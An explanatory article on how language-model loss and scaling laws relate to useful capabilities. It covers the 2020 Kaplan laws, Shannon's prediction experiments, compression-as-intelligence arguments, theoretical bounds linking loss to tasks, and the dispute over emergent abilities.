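# Lower language-model loss and useful capabilities: what was known before GPT-3, and what can be forecast now

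## What the 2020 scaling laws predicted and what they left out

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Large ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large collections of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that estimates a model's average prediction error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted three such formulas to models built at OpenAI.

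In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of the largest one used to fit the formulas. Training it was expensive, and a lower prediction error isn't useful in itself. The expense was justified only if a model that predicted text better would also do other things better, such as translating or answering questions, and if people wanted those things done. The formulas predicted only the error, so evidence for both conditions had to come from elsewhere.

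### How a language model is trained and scored

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the OpenAI experiments, the vocabulary had 50,257 entries and an average word took 1.4 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy model that has a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

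Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the text, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to slightly raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

The score is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 nats if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over text they kept out of training, and lower is better.

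Suppose a model has processed "She poured the tea into" from the text "She poured the tea into the old blue cup". The figures below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token in the text | Probability given by the model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| old | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| blue | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cup | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The four losses add up to 8.29, so the average loss is 2.07 nats per token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, here about 8. This means the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in predicting the roll of a fair eight-sided die. If a better model doubled the probability of "cup" to 0.50 and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall to 1.90 and the perplexity to 6.7.

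Because the loss is an average per token, it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, and Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer. The loss also has a floor above zero, because a writer could have put "chipped" where the text has "old", and no model can predict with certainty which word the writer picked. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the expected loss into the entropy of language, which no model can remove, and an excess that a better model can reduce. The loss figure alone does not show how much comes from each part.

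Testing a model on a task also uses the probabilities it assigns to words, but it measures something different from loss. To test whether a model can judge if a film review is favourable, a researcher can give it the review followed by "The sentiment is" and check whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability. The result is usually reported as the percentage of correct answers. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts words, from accuracy on tasks such as question answering and translation, which must be measured separately for each task.

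*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sorts ways of testing a model on a task by how much task-specific data they need. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which changes its parameters. Few-shot testing leaves the parameters unchanged. To test translation, for example, the researcher puts English sentences paired with their French translations, typically 10 to 100 pairs, into the model's input, followed by a final English sentence, and the model continues the text. In zero-shot testing, the input contains an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, and no examples.

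### The three laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents with about 16 billion words. The documents were web pages linked from Reddit posts that earned at least three points from other users, a rough filter for pages that people found interesting. The researchers set aside 660 million tokens as a test set. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the lookup tables that turn tokens and positions into numbers, and their training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

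Over this range the loss followed a separate power law in parameters, data and compute, meaning that multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. The law for parameters assumes ample text and training to near convergence. The law for data assumes a large model whose training stops when the test loss stops improving. The law for compute assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for the budget. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. On their standard training schedule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed roughly 14 petaflop-days.

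| Resource | Fitted law for the loss | Tenfold increase multiplies the loss by | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |

The exponents in these laws determine how fast the loss falls with scale. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. For compute the exponent is 0.050, and 10 to the power of −0.050 is 0.89, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The returns diminish steeply, but their regularity made the result valuable to anyone planning a larger model. The formula for model size gives a loss of 2.74 nats (a perplexity of about 16) at 150 million parameters, 2.30 nats (a perplexity of 10) at 1.5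 billion, and 1.93 nats (a perplexity of about 7) at 15 billion, which is ten times the size of the largest model in the study.

Design details mattered little by comparison. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A developer could therefore assume that a planned model's loss would depend mainly on the resources used to train it.

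Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off, because a pure power law heads towards zero and the loss cannot reach it. They also found where their formulas begin to contradict each other. Under their method for using compute efficiently, the amount of training text grows slowly, and eventually the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss predicted for that much text. The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way in the resources. They conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

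Later work kept the regularity but changed the formula. The form in common use today adds a constant for the lowest achievable loss, and only the excess above that floor follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the constant can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the corrected rule that a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the excess loss by 10 to the power of minus the exponent, and says that this describes one family of models over the range where it was fitted.

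How large an improvement looks depends on where the floor is. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute would lower the loss from 2.30 nats to 2.05, a drop of 11 percent. If the floor were 1.7 nats, the same step would remove about two fifths of the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues similarly remarked that near the floor even a small decrease might represent a significant gain in quality, but they had no measurement of quality to check this against.

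The 2020 paper's advice on how to use extra compute held up less well. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into a larger model, with about five times the parameters and twice the data for each tenfold increase in compute. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found, in the Chinchilla paper, that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as whether to count the embedding lookup tables as parameters and how to tune small models, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). In their own experiments, tuning mattered most. They could see no scaling law when they tried four training configurations at each model size, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256. A scaling law thus describes the best loss that careful training can reach, and a poorly tuned model can have a much higher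 loss.

Evidence also suggests that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the original law implies. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) split the loss of 32 models into three parts and found that only one, which reflects how high the correct token ranks among the candidates, reliably follows a power law. This part makes up 80 to 90 percent of the loss in small models, but its share shrinks as models grow, which would explain the slowdown. Larger models with more data still reach a lower loss, by amounts that smaller runs can help to estimate.

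### Lower loss on other kinds of text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models were also better at predicting kinds of text they had not been trained on. They tested models trained only on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and measured their loss on English Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. On each collection, loss fell with model size, with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. Loss was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount.

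How a model reached a given loss also made no difference. A large model partway through its training and a smaller one at the end of its training had about the same loss on books if they had the same loss on WebText2. The gain from scale was therefore not specific to one source, and the loss on one collection could serve as a proxy for the loss on several others.

More recent work has turned this observation into a forecasting method. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) fits functions that convert the loss on one body of text into the loss on another, including when a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits such curves to between 200 and 800 saved model versions at a time and attributes their shape to the training data.

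In all these cases, both axes show loss, the average surprise per token of running text, whether the text comes from web pages or novels. If a model's loss falls on both English and French books, it has become better at predicting both, but that doesn't show whether it can translate. Testing translation requires giving the model an English sentence and judging the French it produces, and the model might just continue in English. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that while loss on held-out text can follow a clean power law, scores on individual tasks may improve, stall or get worse as models grow.

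*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) states in its summary that "performance" improves smoothly with scale and that larger language models will "perform better". Readers can easily miss that both phrases refer to test loss. The paper reports no scores on downstream tasks, which are tasks other than predicting general text, such as question answering and translation.

In their closing discussion, Kaplan and colleagues left for later research the question of whether a steadily falling loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They added that smooth quantitative change can hide large qualitative change, citing the slogan "more is different". An economy, for example, can grow steadily for decades without the growth figures indicating which inventions lie behind it. Similarly, they suggested, a smooth fall in loss might conceal what look like abrupt changes in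 capability. This was hopeful, since it allowed for abilities that nobody had yet seen, but they were also admitting that the loss curve would not show which abilities were coming, or when.

### The scaling bet

By early 2020, then, a developer could estimate the loss of a model far larger than any yet built. To justify paying for that model took a longer argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Loss keeps falling as models, data and compute grow.
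2. Lower loss brings better performance on tasks.
3. It brings enough of an improvement at a scale that someone can afford.
4. That performance is useful to people who want work done.

The scaling bet is the decision to spend heavily on larger models in the expectation that they will have useful abilities. It succeeds only if all four premises are true, and any of them can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

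The Kaplan laws are evidence that loss keeps falling, but applying them to GPT-3 meant extrapolating, because GPT-3 was two orders of magnitude larger than the largest model in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and they warned that without one it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Still, the trend had stayed straight across six orders of magnitude in model size, with no sign of bending at the largest sizes.

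The laws provide no evidence that lower loss improves task performance, because they don't include task scores. Even if every exponent in the table is correct, the extra accuracy could all come from better predictions of phrasing and punctuation.

The 2020 scaling laws predicted how much compute a lower loss would require, but not how much a particular ability would require. Starting from 2.3 nats, the compute law predicts that reaching 2.0 nats takes about 16 times the compute, and reaching 1.8 nats takes about 135 times. If reliable translation arrived at 2.0 nats, a company might be able to afford the training; if it arrived at 1.8, the training would cost about eight times as much. Without a curve relating loss to translation quality, nobody could tell how much to budget, or whether any reachable loss would be low enough.

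Usefulness is even further removed from the quantities in the formulas. A model can score well on a reading test and still be too unreliable, slow or hard to instruct for real work. Measuring usefulness requires users, or at least tasks that resemble what users want.

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues set out the reasoning behind GPT-3. They wrote that log loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks" and that there was evidence it improved smoothly with scale. They therefore thought it plausible that a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions and examples in its input would also grow strongly with scale, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. The only work they cite for the two claims about loss is the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which documents the smooth improvement but gives no data on the correlation with downstream tasks, saying only that it should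 be investigated.

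## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding it

Brown and colleagues gave no data for their claim that lower loss goes with better task performance, but there was an argument for expecting it, parts of which were decades old. People put facts, calculations, translations and reasoning into writing. To give the next word the right probability, a model must take account of whatever led the writer to choose it, whether that was a rule of grammar, a date or a step in a proof. A perfect predictor would therefore have to reproduce the knowledge and skill behind the text. Learning spelling and common phrases can lower the loss only so far, so a model whose loss keeps falling must eventually learn the harder regularities too.

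Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing Wikipedia, illustrates this argument in the FAQ for the prize, the *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, by removing twelve words from a passage about markup languages. A reader can guess that the words missing before "documents" are HTML and XML just by matching patterns, because both appear before "documents" earlier in the passage. Filling in "two" before a list of two items takes some idea of counting, and only someone who knows markup languages is likely to supply "attribute values". A reader who understands more can restore more of the missing words, so Hutter can delete more without losing information.

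### Shannon's guessing game

The measurements behind this argument go back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, using the 26 letters and the space. After each wrong guess, he supplied the correct character. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a text can continue in the most ways. In a second version, the person kept guessing each character until they got it right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

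More context made the guesses much more accurate. In samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 47% of the time when the subject knew the three preceding letters, and 80% of the time when the subject knew the preceding hundred.

Shannon then connected prediction to compression. If the guesser had an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses, the twin could reconstruct the passage from the corrections alone. Better guesses need fewer corrections, so the message is shorter. From such experiments, Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. A language model's loss is the same quantity in different units. Shannon measured bits per letter, while scaling laws use nats per token, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

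Shannon credited his subjects with enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of English, but he did not claim that a machine that predicted text as well as they did would be intelligent.

### Compression as a test for AI

Mahoney (1999) claimed in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that predicting text well requires understanding it. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?"

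He set out the reasoning more fully in a later essay. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, supposes that a machine can compute P(s), the probability that a person would write the string s, for every string. Given a question q, the probability of an answer a is then

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. A machine that draws its answers from this distribution answers as people do, and the judge has nothing to go on. The derivation assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one distribution, though Mahoney argues that dropping this assumption only makes the test easier for the machine. The machine would also give wrong answers as often as people do. What the argument promises is human performance, including human mistakes.

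The 1999 paper also reports a small experiment in which Mahoney ran seven compression programs on two English novels. The best needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, while experiments with people had put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3. He then scrambled the other novel by swapping pairs of letters, words or phrases, which left the amount of information in the file unchanged. Scrambling worsened the better compressors' results more, so they must have been making more use of grammar and word order. This was evidence that better prediction goes with greater use of linguistic structure, though the programs could not be tested on any other task.

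Text does not record everything people know. Mahoney conceded that nobody learns to swim or to recognise a face by reading, but he thought that writing can convey any knowledge a written test can detect. A blind person, for example, can learn that the sky is blue by being told. He called it an open question whether a machine could learn language from unlabelled text alone, and wrote that it was "not known" whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

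Hutter's prize, which began in 2006, turned the idea into a contest to compress the first 100 million characters of a copy of Wikipedia. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so an entrant can't hide the text inside it. The record table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives a starting point of 1.466 bits per character and a record of 1.319 by May 2007. That July, Baldrson, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, announced in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that compression had almost reached the human range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that Shannon had estimated.

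The record fell below 1.3 in 2009 and reached 1.225 in 2017, but nobody considered the winning programs artificially intelligent. The threshold was a poor one because Shannon's range was for ordinary prose in a 27-character alphabet, while the Wikipedia file is full of markup, some of which compresses easily. Mahoney also pointed out that nobody had measured how well people could predict that file. An argument that a "low enough" loss implies understanding is hard to test without knowing what that threshold is.

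The contest also had little effect on the field. Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* attributes this to the rule that counts program size as part of the compressed size, because the rule excludes large models. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per character would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size.

### The shared minimum

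OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), made the argument in terms of training objectives. Its starting point is that a task can be written as text. A translation exercise, for example, becomes a sequence of the instruction "translate to french", an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training scores a model only on the French words, which are the answer, while language modelling scores it on every word in the sequence.

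Let ℓₜ be the expected loss at position t and Hₜ the entropy at that position, which is the lowest value ℓₜ can take. The two objectives are then

- language modelling: minimise the sum of ℓₜ over all positions;
- supervised training: minimise the sum of ℓₜ over the answer positions only.

If the model is flexible enough to reach Hₜ everywhere at once, the first sum is at its minimum only when ℓₜ = Hₜ at every position. These include the answer positions, so Radford and colleagues concluded that a model at the global minimum of the first sum must also be at the global minimum of the second. A model that predicted all such sequences perfectly would translate as well as any supervised model could.

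The reasoning is sound, but it applies only at the minimum loss. Above that, a model can lower its total loss by improving on English sentences without improving on French ones. Radford and colleagues recognised this, writing that the problem becomes "whether we are able to, in practice, optimize the unsupervised objective to convergence". In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. GPT-2 was still underfitting its training text when they published, so it had not reached the minimum.

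Ordinary web pages are also much messier than formatted exercises. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks demonstrated in web text, because doing so helps it predict that text. They found such demonstrations in their training data, including a remark that the word "perfume" sounds somewhat better in French, followed by "parfum", and a quotation in French with its English translation. To find out whether a model would learn from such fragments, they tested GPT-2 on tasks with no further training.

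### How fast would the abilities arrive?

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs to know what the next tenfold increase will bring, which can't be forecast from an argument about perfect prediction. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, Mahoney made an early estimate from the trend in compression results, inferring that solving AI would take between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, about four times the upper figure, and was nowhere near passing the Turing test.

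Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a pseudonymous essay published after GPT-3, makes the argument by describing what a network learns as its loss falls. A network that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist and how they are punctuated lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits. Each further improvement takes more training and removes less loss, but Gwern argues that "the last bits are deepest" because the remaining errors are the interesting ones, such as losing track of whether a character is alive.

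That conclusion can also count against scaling, because if the most valuable abilities come last, they may require more resources than anyone has. Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because AI theory already contained algorithms that would solve everything given computers larger than the universe. Training might need more text than exists, the models might have to be absurdly large, or the architecture might stop improving at a mediocre level. A network might also keep absorbing facts and phrases indefinitely without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, though Gwern knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that such abilities would appear where they did.

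In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling, that it might reach the entropy of text, and that a model which had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, but objected that none of this shows that models improve fast enough to matter. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take ten times the compute, or 10¹⁰⁰ times. In one scenario, most of the abilities people care about depend on the last small reductions in loss before it reaches the entropy, where the differences are too small for an ordinary test set to distinguish from noise. The post was published as an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it, but this objection doesn't depend on the post's more pessimistic predictions.

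The argument supports the scaling bet's premise that lower loss brings better task performance, but only in the limit. It doesn't support the premise that enough of the improvement comes at an affordable scale. nostalgebraist observed that enthusiasts based that premise only on GPT-3 being better than GPT-2.

Loss fell by about a quarter between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from about 2.3 nats per token to 1.73. Gwern estimated that it had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30 percent would bring, but the 3.3 figure is in bits per token. If the fall was only about a quarter, GPT-3's new abilities came with a much smaller drop in loss than Gwern supposed.

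### A bound for classification tasks

The first theorem to connect a language model's loss with its performance on tasks came out five months after GPT-3. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, studied text classification, such as judging film reviews from the words a model expects next. Their classifier multiplies each word's probability by a weight, positive for words like "good" and negative for words like "boring", then adds up the results and uses the sign of the total. For a model with excess loss ε, they proved that

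classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The model's loss minus the lowest achievable loss |
| τ | The classification loss that remains even with perfect next-word probabilities |
| B | The largest weight the classifier may give to any word; it must be large if the telling words are rare |
| γ | Roughly, the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task's text |

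The proof has three steps. First, a small change in the classifier's output changes the classification loss by at most a similar amount. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the model's probabilities can be from the true ones when the excess loss is small. Third, the error on the task's text is at most 1/γ times the average error on all text.

The main assumption is that τ is small, meaning that next-word probabilities are enough to solve the task. Saunshi and colleagues checked this with a small GPT-2 model. A classifier using the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words classified the sentiment of film reviews with 82.6 percent accuracy, or 85.4 percent when a short prompt followed each review. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4 percent without the prompt and 92.3 percent with it.

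The bound is a weak guarantee. Take B = 1 and a task whose text makes up a thousandth of the pretraining data. The excess loss must be below 0.000005 nats to bring the square-root term down to 0.1, which is very close to nostalgebraist's last sliver. The requirement is this strict because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on the text that matters for the task. Saunshi and colleagues expected real errors to be spread more evenly, and they proved a tighter bound for that case. Both bounds cover only classification with a classifier fitted to labelled examples, not translation or answering questions in free text. They are also only upper limits on error, so they can't show that a model with a higher loss will fail.

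### A theory of skills

Sanjeev Arora, who helped prove that theorem, later developed a more general approach with Anirudh Goyal. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* treats language as a very large number of short texts, each of which takes k skills to understand. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood a text. One example is Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question, all of which is excess loss.

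The theory depends on two assumptions. One is that the average loss on such questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of the excess loss on ordinary text. The other is that each text draws its k skills at random from a long list. Without random mixing, all the errors could fall on texts that need the same few skills. With it, Arora and Goyal can limit how concentrated the errors are. Suppose the model makes mistakes on a share θ of the texts. Choose a share α of skills to leave out of the guarantee, and a factor β greater than 1, with αβ below 1. Their condition can be rearranged as

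H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ ‖ α),

where H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and D is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities αβ and α. When the condition holds, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of no more than βθ. For example, if the model makes mistakes on 10 percent of texts and each text needs 16 skills, then at least 80 percent of skills have an error rate of 25 percent or less.

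A corollary is that halving the excess loss extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs of skills. On the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, this takes about ten times the scale, and a thousandfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of eight. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² such groups, far more than any training set could contain, so the model must be handling combinations it has never seen. This result gives a reason to expect more than memorisation from a model trained only to predict text.

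Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't identify which skills a model will have. Any particular ability, such as arithmetic, may belong to the 20 percent left out of the guarantee. The theory also takes the scaling law as given. They acknowledge that it can't predict how fast the loss falls within a particular kind of text, such as mathematics or code, or, therefore, how fast the skills specific to that text improve. The assumption linking test questions to excess loss has only limited support. They prove that suitable questions exist, but describe the ones in their proof as fairly artificial.

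In Arora and Goyal's account, skills improve gradually as loss falls. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives sudden jumps from a different definition of skills. In its model of learning, a language model acquires advanced skills from concepts and simpler skills, and it can do a task only once a chain of connections links every pair of skills the task needs. As the language model grows, those connections can form over a narrow range of sizes, so an ability missing from smaller models appears in larger ones.

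## Why an average loss does not fix any particular ability

Loss is an average over every token in a test set, and most abilities affect only a small share of those tokens. A model can therefore gain an ability while its loss hardly changes, and two models with the same loss can have different abilities. Most tests of ability also give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, whereas loss falls with any increase in the probability of the correct token.

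### Rare skills and the average

Suppose a skill, such as carrying a digit in long addition, matters for one token in 10,000. Suppose also that at those positions a model without the skill gives the correct token a probability of 4.5 percent, and a model with the skill gives it 90 percent. The skill lowers the loss at those positions by 3 nats, from 3.1 to 0.1. The average loss over all the tokens in the test set falls by 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0003 nats.

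Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between training runs with different random seeds, which set such things as a network's starting values. That is about 67 times the 0.0003 nats saved by learning to carry digits. Under their compute law, a model at 2.3 nats would get the same improvement from 0.26 percent more compute, so nobody could tell from the losses of two models whether one of them had learned the skill.

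A researcher who knew which tokens depend on the skill could easily detect it by measuring the loss on those tokens alone. At one token in 10,000, the 660 million tokens that Kaplan and colleagues set aside for testing would contain 66,000 of them, and the loss on those would drop from 3.1 nats to 0.1. But the researcher would have to think of the skill first and then pick out the tokens, which amounts to writing a test for that skill.

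Large improvements in the average loss are just as hard to interpret. Ten times the compute lowers the loss from 2.30 nats to 2.05, the same reduction as learning about 830 skills of this kind, provided they affect different tokens. A model could achieve the same reduction without learning any of the 830, by raising the probability of the correct word by a typical 28 percent throughout ordinary prose. The scaling law predicts the total reduction but not how it is distributed. Even if the model learned every skill suddenly, the loss curve would look smooth, because it would combine several hundred drops of 0.0003 nats each at different points in training.

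This calculation treats skills as independent, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Grammar affects a large share of tokens, so a model can't reach a low loss without learning it. Learning to follow a long argument might also help with many kinds of text. If so, a lower average loss is good evidence that a model has become more skilled in general. It is still weak evidence about any one skill, especially a rare one.

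### All-or-nothing scoring

Testing a skill directly raises a different problem. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token of the answer, in nats | Chance of getting all ten right |
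|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Raising the chance per token from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. A model in the table's first row would usually score zero on a test with 200 questions.

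In general, the score equals e^(−nℓ), where n is the number of tokens in the answer and ℓ is the task loss, the average loss on those tokens. Each time the task loss halves, the new score is the square root of the old one, so a score of 0.1 percent rises to about 3 percent, then 18, then 42. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about any metric of the form xⁿ. If researchers measure only a few widely spaced points on such a curve, a steady improvement looks like the sudden appearance of an ability. Developers usually release a few model sizes, each several times larger than the last, so researchers tend to have widely spaced points.

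This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On few-shot tests, this means models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. They compared results from several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. According to a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they listed 137 such abilities.

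Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. If they were right, a developer could hope that further scaling would bring new abilities, but couldn't say which ones or at what cost.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. They argued that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities appear emergent, while linear or continuous metrics produce smooth, predictable changes (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). They replotted many of the step-like results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist. Wei and colleagues had themselves considered that the metric might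 be part of the explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### What a change of metric leaves unexplained

Changing the metric doesn't change what users need. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, which is often why researchers call an ability emergent. They didn't deny that such errors matter or tell researchers to stop using all-or-nothing tests.

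Their reply does suggest a way to make forecasts. A researcher can measure the task loss in small models, extrapolate it, and convert the result into a score. This requires a trend for the task loss, but Kaplan and colleagues had fitted trends only for the loss on general text. The conversion also magnifies errors. If the forecast of the task loss is wrong by 0.05 nats per token, the predicted score is wrong by a factor of 1.6 for a ten-token answer and about 150 for a 100-token answer.

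On multiple-choice tests, a continuous metric can also improve while the ability stays absent. Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how well models predicted the text of correct options in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and found smooth improvement on almost all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that the wrong options may become more likely at the same time. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 1 percent, and a larger model gives each of them 10 percent. The perplexity of the correct option falls from 100 to 10, but both models can only guess. Xia and colleagues had already observed that models got better at predicting the wrong options too, and that predictions for correct and wrong options began to diverge only late in training.

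The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for some tasks, has a similar weakness. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with full certainty scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each letter 25 percent scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model's answers depend on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability. By this standard, they found that only the largest model did better than guessing on the four BIG-bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had replotted. That conclusion depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

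Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens for each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

On eight of the tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), C-Eval (a similar test in Chinese), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

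Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exam tests with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability the models gave to the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as their accuracy. The Brier score had been improving before that point but was still no better than 0.75.

This is good evidence that scores on the exam tests start to improve late. The evidence from the word problems is weaker, because Du and colleagues report only whether the final answer was exactly right, and all-or-nothing scoring could produce the same curve. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one tokenizer and one collection of text, so it can't be applied to other models. The change was also less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests, since scores rose from the level of guessing without a sudden jump once the loss fell below the threshold.

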